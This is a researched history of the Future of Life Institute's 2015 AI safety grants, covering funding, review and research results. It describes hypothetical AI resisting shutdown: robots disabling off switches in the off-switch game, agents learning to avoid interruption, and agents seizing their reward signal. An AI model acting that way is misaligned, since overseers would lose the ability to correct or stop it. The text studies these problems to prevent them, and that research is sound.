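# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety research grants, funded by Elon Musk

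## From Musk's donation to 37 grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, ran a competition for research grants in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing things people do not want. It was the first peer-reviewed grants program on the subject, according to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the rest came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

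### The conference, the letter and the pledge

The competition grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. FLI brought together 79 people, according to its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for the meeting. Most of the guests were AI researchers from universities and companies, but some were economists, lawyers and philosophers. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organizers kept the press out so that people would talk candidly. Musk spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the conjecture that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human ability.

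An open letter followed within days. By January 11, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By the end of the year it had 8,600 signatures. The mildly worded letter, which FLI hosts as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind all signed.

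Musk did too, and on January 15 he pledged $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted his reason, which was that leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered and he agreed with them. CSER (2015) reported the same day that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

The letter came with a research priorities document, which FLI made the basis of its call for proposals. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published, divides the computer science research into four areas. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification, as developers did for seL4, the core of an operating system. Validity concerns whether the specification itself is good. For example, a robot vacuum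 cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible will dump its dirt and pick it up again. Security means protecting a system from manipulation by outsiders, for instance by using software that learns to detect intrusions. Control means that people can still intervene once the system is running, as when an automated car returns the steering to its driver.

A proof about an AI system has the form "if assumptions φ hold in the environment, then the behavior meets requirements ψ". A system that passes can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues used the same four headings for a second, long-term list about systems far more capable than those of 2015. That list includes reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable agent might seize control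 of the reward signal and neglect the task its designers intended.

Few of the researchers FLI hoped to attract thought such systems were close. The document justified the research by comparing it to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of fire is not negligible, and few experts would claim with great confidence that the chance of very capable AI was negligible.

### The call for proposals

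FLI published the call for proposals on January 22, a week after the pledge. Applicants had until March 1 to send a short proposal, and those FLI invited to continue had until May 17 to send a full one. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) scheduled the grants to be announced on July 1 and to start on September 1.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out the terms of its request for proposals (RFP). A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay a small team for up to three years of work on a focused question. A center grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would found a research center on AI policy. The center would identify policies worth considering, choose criteria for judging them (such as whether anyone could verify compliance or whether a rule would stifle useful technology), and forecast how AI might develop under each policy.

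Every proposal had to be "topical" and "impactful". To be topical, research had to aim explicitly at making AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but it also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions looked like first steps toward solving long-term ones. Impact meant expected benefit per dollar. Reviewers were to consider scientific rigor, the team's qualifications, what a grant might do for someone's career, and the chance of success multiplied by its importance, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win a grant if success would be important enough. The call also encouraged tight budgets, which gave cheap proposals an edge.

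The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone. It warned in its call for proposals that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a bad candidate for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI said it would not fund researchers who repackaged their usual, fairly mainstream program to suit the competition, which it called "fishing for money", and would not renew such a grant if it made one by mistake. That threat had some force, because a committee would review each multi-year grant annually and could cut, raise or end it.

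Overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for general running costs, could not exceed 15%. Principal investigators (the researchers responsible for a grant) needed no academic credentials, and no host institution until the full proposal. The call also went out to effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good and was already interested in AI risk. The version that reached them, *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, said that a first proposal of 300 to 1,000 words would take only modest preparation.

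### Two rounds of review

About 300 researchers applied, asking for a total of $105 million, about 17 times what FLI had available. According to the annual report, there were 16 reviewers. FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, as is usual in academic grant-making, but described the first-round reviewers as mostly professors, with some industry experts.

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely since its announcement because it was considering adding money. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. According to its own account of the grant, Open Philanthropy told FLI around May to expect at least $1 million.

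Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 of them did. In a review written a year and a half into the grants, Open Philanthropy said it had the impression, but was not certain, that those 10 would have been rejected in the first round without him. The panel eventually funded four and rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or had already been withdrawn. Four in ten is higher than the overall rate of 37 in about 300, but any proposal that reached the second round had better odds than the overall rate.

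Musk had pledged $10 million, but only $6 million was available for 2015 because FLI had planned the competition as a first wave. FLI meant to put the other $4 million into whichever areas turned out most promising, as Kumar (2015) wrote in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The $6 million had to be paid out over three years, at $2 million a year.

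The even schedule caused trouble because most applicants wanted roughly the same sum each year and the grants were all due to start together. If the first year's $2 million included $400,000 for one-year projects, the second and third years would cost only $1.6 million each, leaving $800,000 of Musk's money unspent. FLI could spend the full $6 million only if practically every project ran for three years.

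To deal with this, Open Philanthropy could put its own money into the shorter projects. It also asked some applicants who had planned for one or two years to spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed. Lempel helped redraw the budgets, and by the later review's estimate, about ten projects would have been worse off without his help.

The panel met in late June to decide the awards. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much Open Philanthropy gave. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

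About eight of the 37 grants were "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. In August 2015 it thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded these projects without its help. By the later review it was less sure, and thought FLI might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. It also thought some of the winners would fairly likely have found money elsewhere, although the call had said the grants were for work that nobody else would support. Eight is therefore a reasonable guess at how many projects Open Philanthropy's money added to the round, but it is probably too high an estimate of how many would otherwise never have happened.

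### Where the money went

FLI announced the winners on July 1. Its annual report lists every grant with the amount "recommended" because FLI advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the payments. The listed amounts add up as follows.

| Kind of grant | Number | Total | Share | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% | $20,000 | $342,727 |
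| Center | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | n/a | n/a |
| Conference and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | $69,000 | $180,000 |
| All | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | $20,000 | $1,500,000 |

The itemized total of $6.70 million matches none of the figures that FLI has published. The July announcement put the awards at about $7 million, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put them at nearly $7 million. The annual report, which also contains the itemized list, gives $7.1 million on one page and $7 million on another without reconciling them. FLI's current page on the program gives $6.5 million. The itemized total is the safest to use, but it records what FLI recommended in 2015, not what grantees had received by the end of the program.

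The only center grant, at the top of the advertised range, went to Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford for a joint center with Cambridge. The conference and education money paid for workshops on the responsible development of autonomous machines, a meeting on AI and the future of work, and two training programs in reasoning skills.

In the call for proposals, FLI had guessed that about half of the money would go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. Going by their titles and summaries, seven of the project grants belong to law, ethics, economics or forecasting, and they make up about 11% of the total. That leaves about 60% for computer science. Education fell furthest short of the forecast, receiving less than half of its expected share.

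The project grants were small, with a median of about $130,000. Ten of the 32 were below $100,000, the approximate minimum given in the call for proposals. This was partly because FLI, on the advice of first-round reviewers, had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Three of the grants were between $98,400 and $99,750. Open Philanthropy was later surprised that many three-year projects were running on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

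Open Philanthropy criticized that advice and several other aspects of the process. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, and others did not know whether to negotiate with their universities over the 15% cap on overhead. A full proposal could run to 15 pages, even for a grant that might not reach $100,000, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of giving up. Those applicants stayed in, but some proposals from leading institutions that Open Philanthropy considered strong dropped out between the rounds. It suspected that the budget pressure was partly to blame, but never had the chance to ask the applicants.

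Open Philanthropy thought the same pressure might partly explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Only one winning title mentions deep networks, that of Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems rest on deep learning, so the gap looks larger now than it did then. Open Philanthropy thought that more advance planning, a slower schedule and advice from people who had run AI grant competitions before would have helped. Applicants had less than six weeks between the call and the first deadline, and FLI ran the whole competition with volunteers.

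Open Philanthropy had almost no criticism of the decisions themselves. It called the panel strong and found that the panel's recommendations consistently followed the quality of the proposals, without unduly favoring mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety.

That second point matters because the group involved was small. Thirteen of the 37 principal investigators appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. Their grants come to $3.3 million, about half of the total, and the Oxford center accounts for much of that sum. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and was the first author of the priorities document, received the largest project grant, for work on how machines might learn human values. Some of this overlap was unavoidable, since FLI had invited a good part of a tiny field to its conference. Still, the most detailed outside judgment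 of the panel comes from a funder with its own ties to the people involved. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the version of the write-up that includes the disclosures, describes Daniel Dewey as a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to add money. Dewey had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition. He later joined Open Philanthropy, and its review of the results relies heavily on his opinion of the projects.

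## Learning what people want: the Berkeley and Oxford projects

Stuart Russell's grant of $342,727 funded research on how a machine could learn what people want. A programmer normally gives an AI system its objective, and Russell worried that a very capable system would pursue a badly chosen objective as effectively as a good one. He proposed having the machine learn its objective from people instead. Owain Evans at Oxford ($227,212) studied the same problem with closer attention to human mistakes. Paul Christiano at Berkeley ($50,000) proposed that a machine predict what its operator would have told it to do.

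### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Russell started from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique he had helped develop in the late 1990s. It works backwards from observed behavior to the reward that behavior would maximize. If someone walks to the coffee machine every morning, the algorithm infers that she values coffee. In his abstract for *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, Russell promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of this technique.

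The extension came within a year, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper identified two flaws in having a robot watch people and copy their goals. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee would adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal, always, to maximize the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix, because the standard technique assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, and a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the robot try.

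Their solution was a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot about θ, although nobody has programmed either of them to teach or learn. Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

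One of the paper's examples shows why teaching differs from acting well. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she thought only of her own turn. But the robot could then infer only that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.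 Someone who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a test with simulated humans on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better after watching the teacher. It also learned most when its model of the human allowed for moderate error. If it expected perfect behavior, it could not tell apart the many different preferences that would have led to the same path.

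Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation. In a general cooperative game with hidden information, each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Here only θ is hidden, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its own probabilities for θ. That makes the problem much smaller, but still too large for realistic tasks. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. The calculation still treats the two players as if they had agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's moves, and nobody can program a person to keep to such an agreement.

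The Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2016 lists the 2016 paper under Russell's grant, but FLI was only one of five funders credited in the paper. Another was DARPA. FLI had expected DARPA to turn down researchers who were good candidates for FLI grants, and its prediction that such researchers would struggle to find conventional funding looks too pessimistic in this case.

### The off switch

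Russell's group then applied the game to the worry that a robot might stop people from turning it off. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has turned it off, so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another grantee, had already studied corrigible agents, which do not resist correction or shutdown, but had at best made an agent indifferent to its switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would benefit from leaving the switch alone.

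In their game the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and only the human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
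|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

A robot that could learn nothing more would act on the average of 2 alone. Waiting is worth 6 because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Her decision gives the robot useful information, much as a reliable forecast does for an investor. A random power failure would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to one.

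Human error weakens the robot's incentive to defer. Each mistake lowers the payoff by 10, whether the human blocks a good action or permits a bad one, so the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to ignore her. This threshold is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that leans toward acting should defer as long as the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from her, so any chance of human error is enough to make it bypass the switch.

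Sometimes a robot should not let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off button. Their model assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, rather than erring at a fixed rate. Under either assumption, the robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable.

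Critics can challenge the argument's assumption that the robot's probabilities are reasonable. Suppose the robot's designers gave it a faulty model of human values, and it estimates a 99% chance that the action is good when the true chance is still 60%. The human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. More evidence may not help, since a robot that interprets human behavior through a faulty model can become more confident in the wrong answer.

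Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. They argued that designers must represent the robot's real uncertainty accurately, and they proposed further research on robots that can cope with many kinds of human behavior. Making the robot doubt everything would not solve the problem, because it would then be unable to identify a useful action to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

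This reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and the guarantee fails if that mistake is in the robot's model of what people want. The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

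Later work relaxed several of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the human send messages about her preferences, sometimes at a cost, and allowed for options she could not rank. They again found that an AI system will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

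*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, at each of which an AI agent either acts alone or asks. The original game is the special case with a single decision. In the 2025 version, however, the agent's reason to accept oversight comes from rewards it has learned. This is closer to how developers train today's agents, but it does not require the built-in doubt about human wishes that made the 2016 paper distinctive.

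### A center at Berkeley

In the summer of 2016, Russell received over $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for a new research center at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). This was about 16 times his FLI grant. The center's main purpose was to continue the same research on learning human values, and both 2016 papers credit the center in their acknowledgments. Russell is its director, according to the biography *Stuart Russell* from Cambridge's Bennett School.

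Russell already had a group of students to draw on. In the spring of 2016 he had taught a graduate course, "Human-Compatible AI", to about 20 PhD students and five undergraduates, who kept meeting every week afterward. FLI counts the course among the results of its grant.

The FLI grant probably helped Russell have results and students ready when the larger grant for the center came a year later. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the FLI round, but a funder that wanted to start an academic center for AI safety would have thought of Russell anyway, because he was a prominent professor and the first author of the priorities document.

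### People who make mistakes

According to the summary of Russell's project, a machine that learns from people's behavior should not conclude that they don't care about cancer just because they haven't cured it. Evans made this problem the center of his own project, which ran from 2015 to 2018 with Andreas Stuhlmüller as co-investigator, according to his CV (Evans, 2020).

Most algorithms for inferring preferences treated human error as random noise, but real mistakes follow patterns. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such an algorithm will infer that she wants to smoke. It might predict her behavior very well and still be wrong about her values.

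*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people as making two kinds of systematic error. The first is false belief. Each simulated person assigns probabilities to facts about the world, such as an 85% chance that a shop is open, and plans accordingly even if the shop is closed.

The second is inconsistency over time, which economists often describe with hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its face value, where k measures impatience. If k = 1, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at only $55, so she takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, she values them at about $3.23 and $3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. People procrastinate in much the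 same way, planning to do a dull task next week and then putting it off again when the week comes.

People differ in whether they foresee giving in to temptation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. She prefers the cafe, but near the store the temptation is too strong and she goes in. In the model, she is "naive" because she did not foresee this. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", meaning that she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

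The program works backwards from paths like these. For many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, it calculates how likely a person with that combination would be to take the observed path. It gives the highest probabilities to the combinations that fit best. Often several fit, and the program keeps them all as possible explanations. For example, if Beth's longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

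Evans and colleagues checked the model's inferences by asking people to interpret the same behavior. In one test, 50 people saw someone make three trips, two to the donut store and one to the vegetarian cafe by Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, despite the two visits to the donut store, and 54% of the human judges agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

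The two percentages are close, but they are weak evidence, because about 27 people chose the cafe and 23 the donut store, which is nearly an even split. The other experiments are more persuasive. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of the two routes, most fell into categories that the model could represent, and the top three categories were the same for people and the model. People mentioned false beliefs and temptation unprompted.

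Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect standard because people can misread one another, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better one. Their scenarios were small grids with a few restaurants, which people could judge from everyday experience. A system inferring someone's values from years of complicated decisions would face many more possible combinations of motive and mistake, with no obvious way to check which was right.

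This paper lists the FLI grant as support for all three authors. DARPA and the US Navy's research office also supported Evans's co-authors. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, described a second paper from the project, which added procrastination and short-sighted planning and showed that algorithms assuming perfect rationality can make arbitrarily large errors. Evans also led the writing of a free online textbook, agentmodels.org, with software that let readers build such models.

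Researchers are still examining the assumption that Evans questioned. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley paper co-authored by Russell, studies people who start out acting badly and improve with practice. An observer who treats a beginner's moves as expert ones will misjudge what the beginner is trying to do. The paper proves that for some kinds of learner, an algorithm can still recover the underlying reward to within known limits, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

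### Predicting the operator's answer

Christiano avoided much of this difficulty by proposing a machine that would do what its operator would have told it to do if the operator had been involved. The machine would not have to work out what people value. FLI hosts the proposal in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). Christiano hoped to combine the safety of human control with the speed of a system that runs by itself.

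His post *Human in the counterfactual loop* explains the mechanism. Whenever the system needs guidance, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, and it consults a human only on heads. Either way, it first predicts what the human would answer if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times. These consultations give the predictor real answers to learn from and keep the human practised at giving guidance.

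Because consultations are rare, the human can take hours over each one, or a whole committee can discuss it. The system would then predict careful judgments instead of hasty ones, which deals with some of the human weaknesses Evans had tried to model. When something goes wrong, either the prediction was wrong or the human would have made the same mistake.

Christiano acknowledged that the scheme needs a good predictor and does nothing to stop a system that is already trying to cut people out of its decisions. Another problem described in the proposal is that some decisions are too complex for an unaided human to judge, so predicting the operator's answer is of little use in those cases.

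Christiano later became one of the main developers of training from human feedback. He co-wrote "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017) with researchers including Dario Amodei, a member of FLI's review panel. In the paper's method, people compare examples of an agent's behavior, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the agent trains on the predictions. Christiano and others applied the approach to language models in 2019 and to summarizing text in 2020. AI companies now routinely use human feedback to train chatbots.

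The resemblance to the 2015 proposal is clear, since in both, people judge a small number of cases and a trained predictor estimates their judgments in the rest. But the FLI grant has a documented connection only to an earlier and smaller product, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which carries a note that FLI supported it. FLI's publication list for 2016 has no paper under his name. Other researchers also already had a method for training agents from human feedback, called TAMER. It is fair to say that the $50,000 gave Christiano time to develop and publish his ideas shortly before he did his best-known work, but it would go too far to credit the grant with that work.

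Paul Christiano later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. According to his profile at MATS, a research training program, he heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Christiano's answer to the problem of overly complex decisions also changed the direction of Evans's research. He proposed giving the human overseer help from earlier versions of the AI, so that together they could judge a stronger successor. In 2018 FLI gave Evans and Stuhlmüller a second grant, of $225,000, to test whether people can split hard reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces, as this plan requires. According to the grant's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), agents built with existing methods could stop being aligned with human interests once they surpassed their overseers. The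 abstract lists inverse reinforcement learning, which Evans had spent his first grant trying to improve, as one of those methods.

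## The Oxford center and MIRI: policy, interruptible agents and self-reasoning

Nick Bostrom's grant of $1.5 million was more than four times the size of Russell's. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and had written *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of AI more capable than people. The money was for a center on AI policy, though FLI also credits the grant with a technical paper on machines that learn to avoid interruption. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, received $250,000 for more abstract research, including work on how a machine could trust a successor it had built.

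### The Oxford-Cambridge center

FLI hosts the proposal under the title *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Bostrom's group planned to develop policies that governments and industry leaders could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI. The group wrote that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come only after people had started using them. Safety strategies for AI might take decades to carry out, so they had to be prepared before broadly superhuman AI existed.

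The center opened in 2016 as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Bostrom led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that it hired Miles Brundage as the center's policy research fellow. The center also held workshops, including one on responsible AI development where participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and worked with Open Philanthropy on ideas for large donors.

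Bostrom finished the center's best-known early paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", in April 2016. He asked whether AI developers should share their work, and concluded that sharing would mostly do good in the short term. In the long term, sharing code and research could make the race between developers closer. For example, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend a year on safety and still finish first. If publishing everything cuts its lead to a month, the rivals could overtake it during that year. Sharing safety techniques carries less of this risk, and Bostrom favored it. He also recognized that secrecy makes it easier for one group to monopolize the technology. People still argue about openness, now mostly over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download.

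Brundage helped organize a workshop in February 2017 on how criminals and other bad actors might use AI. It led to a 2018 report, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", whose many co-authors included Dario Amodei from FLI's review panel. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale who had written a policy paper with Bostrom in 2016, joined FHI in 2017 and started its Governance of AI Program. The program became FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

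It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without FLI. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute had raised little more than £4 million before 2016, and that Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. A share of a £1 million grant was therefore a large sum for FHI at the time, but Open Philanthropy would probably have paid for work on AI policy anyway. FLI's money most likely let FHI start a year or two earlier, with a few people already in place when the larger grants came.

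FHI could not spend much of the 2018 grant. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024, according to FHI's closing statement. Sandberg blames a clash between a fast-moving institute and a slow bureaucracy. He reports that getting a small grant into FHI's account once took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. He warns that his history is not unbiased, and the faculty would presumably tell it differently.

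### A robot that learns to avoid interruption

Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, was not a principal investigator, but the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists a paper he wrote with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind under Bostrom's grant. The paper's connection to the grant is loose, since Armstrong's fellowship was named after another donor, Alexander Tamas, and the acknowledgments include thanks to Tamas but no mention of FLI.

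*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its off switch.

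The reward was correct here, but the robot caused problems by treating the human's interventions as part of the task. In the off-switch game, a robot left its switch alone because it could learn something useful from the human's decision. Orseau and Armstrong instead wanted a robot that would learn nothing from interruptions and would behave as if none would ever happen again.

They showed the difficulty with a second example. An agent in room 1 can choose a job that gives a reward of 0.9 per step and keeps it there, or one that gives 1 per step and takes it to room 2. In room 2 it can continue to receive 1 per step, but a human may force it to take an action that gives no reward. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, so receiving 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2.

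| Agent's plan | Value if nobody interrupts | Value if the human interrupts at least half the time in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job that pays 1 | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| Stay with the job that pays 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that counts the interruptions will stay in room 1. Whether it counts them depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, and both keep a table Q of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step they move the entry for the action just taken toward a new estimate:

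- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward and γ is the discount, 0.5 in the example. Suppose the agent moves to room 2 and the human forces the worthless action. Sarsa uses the low value of that action, so the entry for moving to room 2 falls. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in room 2, whatever the agent was forced to do, so its estimate stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having the agent update its table with an action it would have chosen itself when a human interrupts.

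They proved that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa both eventually learn the behavior that would be best without interruptions. They also proved a weaker version for an idealized agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This was their answer to the worry that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. MIRI welcomed the result as a new approach to corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

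The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited learning, and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require an environment where the agent can always get back to any situation, so that no mistake is permanent. The agent also has to keep exploring, so the button cannot work every time. In one of the paper's schedules, the agent obeys a pressed button with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. If c is 1, it still ignores the button about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

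Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the result could extend to policy search, in which an agent adjusts its behavior directly, without needing a table of values. This question matters more now because developers use such methods to train language models. The paper also assumes that the reward is correct, but many of the reasons for wanting an off switch involve rewards that are wrong.

Even so, the paper drew unusual attention. The Future of Humanity Institute counted more than 100 media articles that mentioned it, and FLI thought DeepMind's involvement had helped make concern about controlling AI more mainstream. The paper's result is a good one that removes one way resistance to shutdown can arise.

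### Trusting a successor

MIRI wanted agents to have deeper reasons for accepting correction. Benja Fallenstein's project there aimed to improve toy models of corrigible agents, describe agents that are part of the world they reason about, and find ways for agents to cooperate. The project's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* compares this research to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. In 1903 he derived an equation for rockets in ideal conditions, decades before anyone could launch one into space.

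The existing toy models relied on Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. If an agent would lose 10 points of reward by being switched off, its designers give it 10 points when someone presses the off switch. The agent then has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into a successor.

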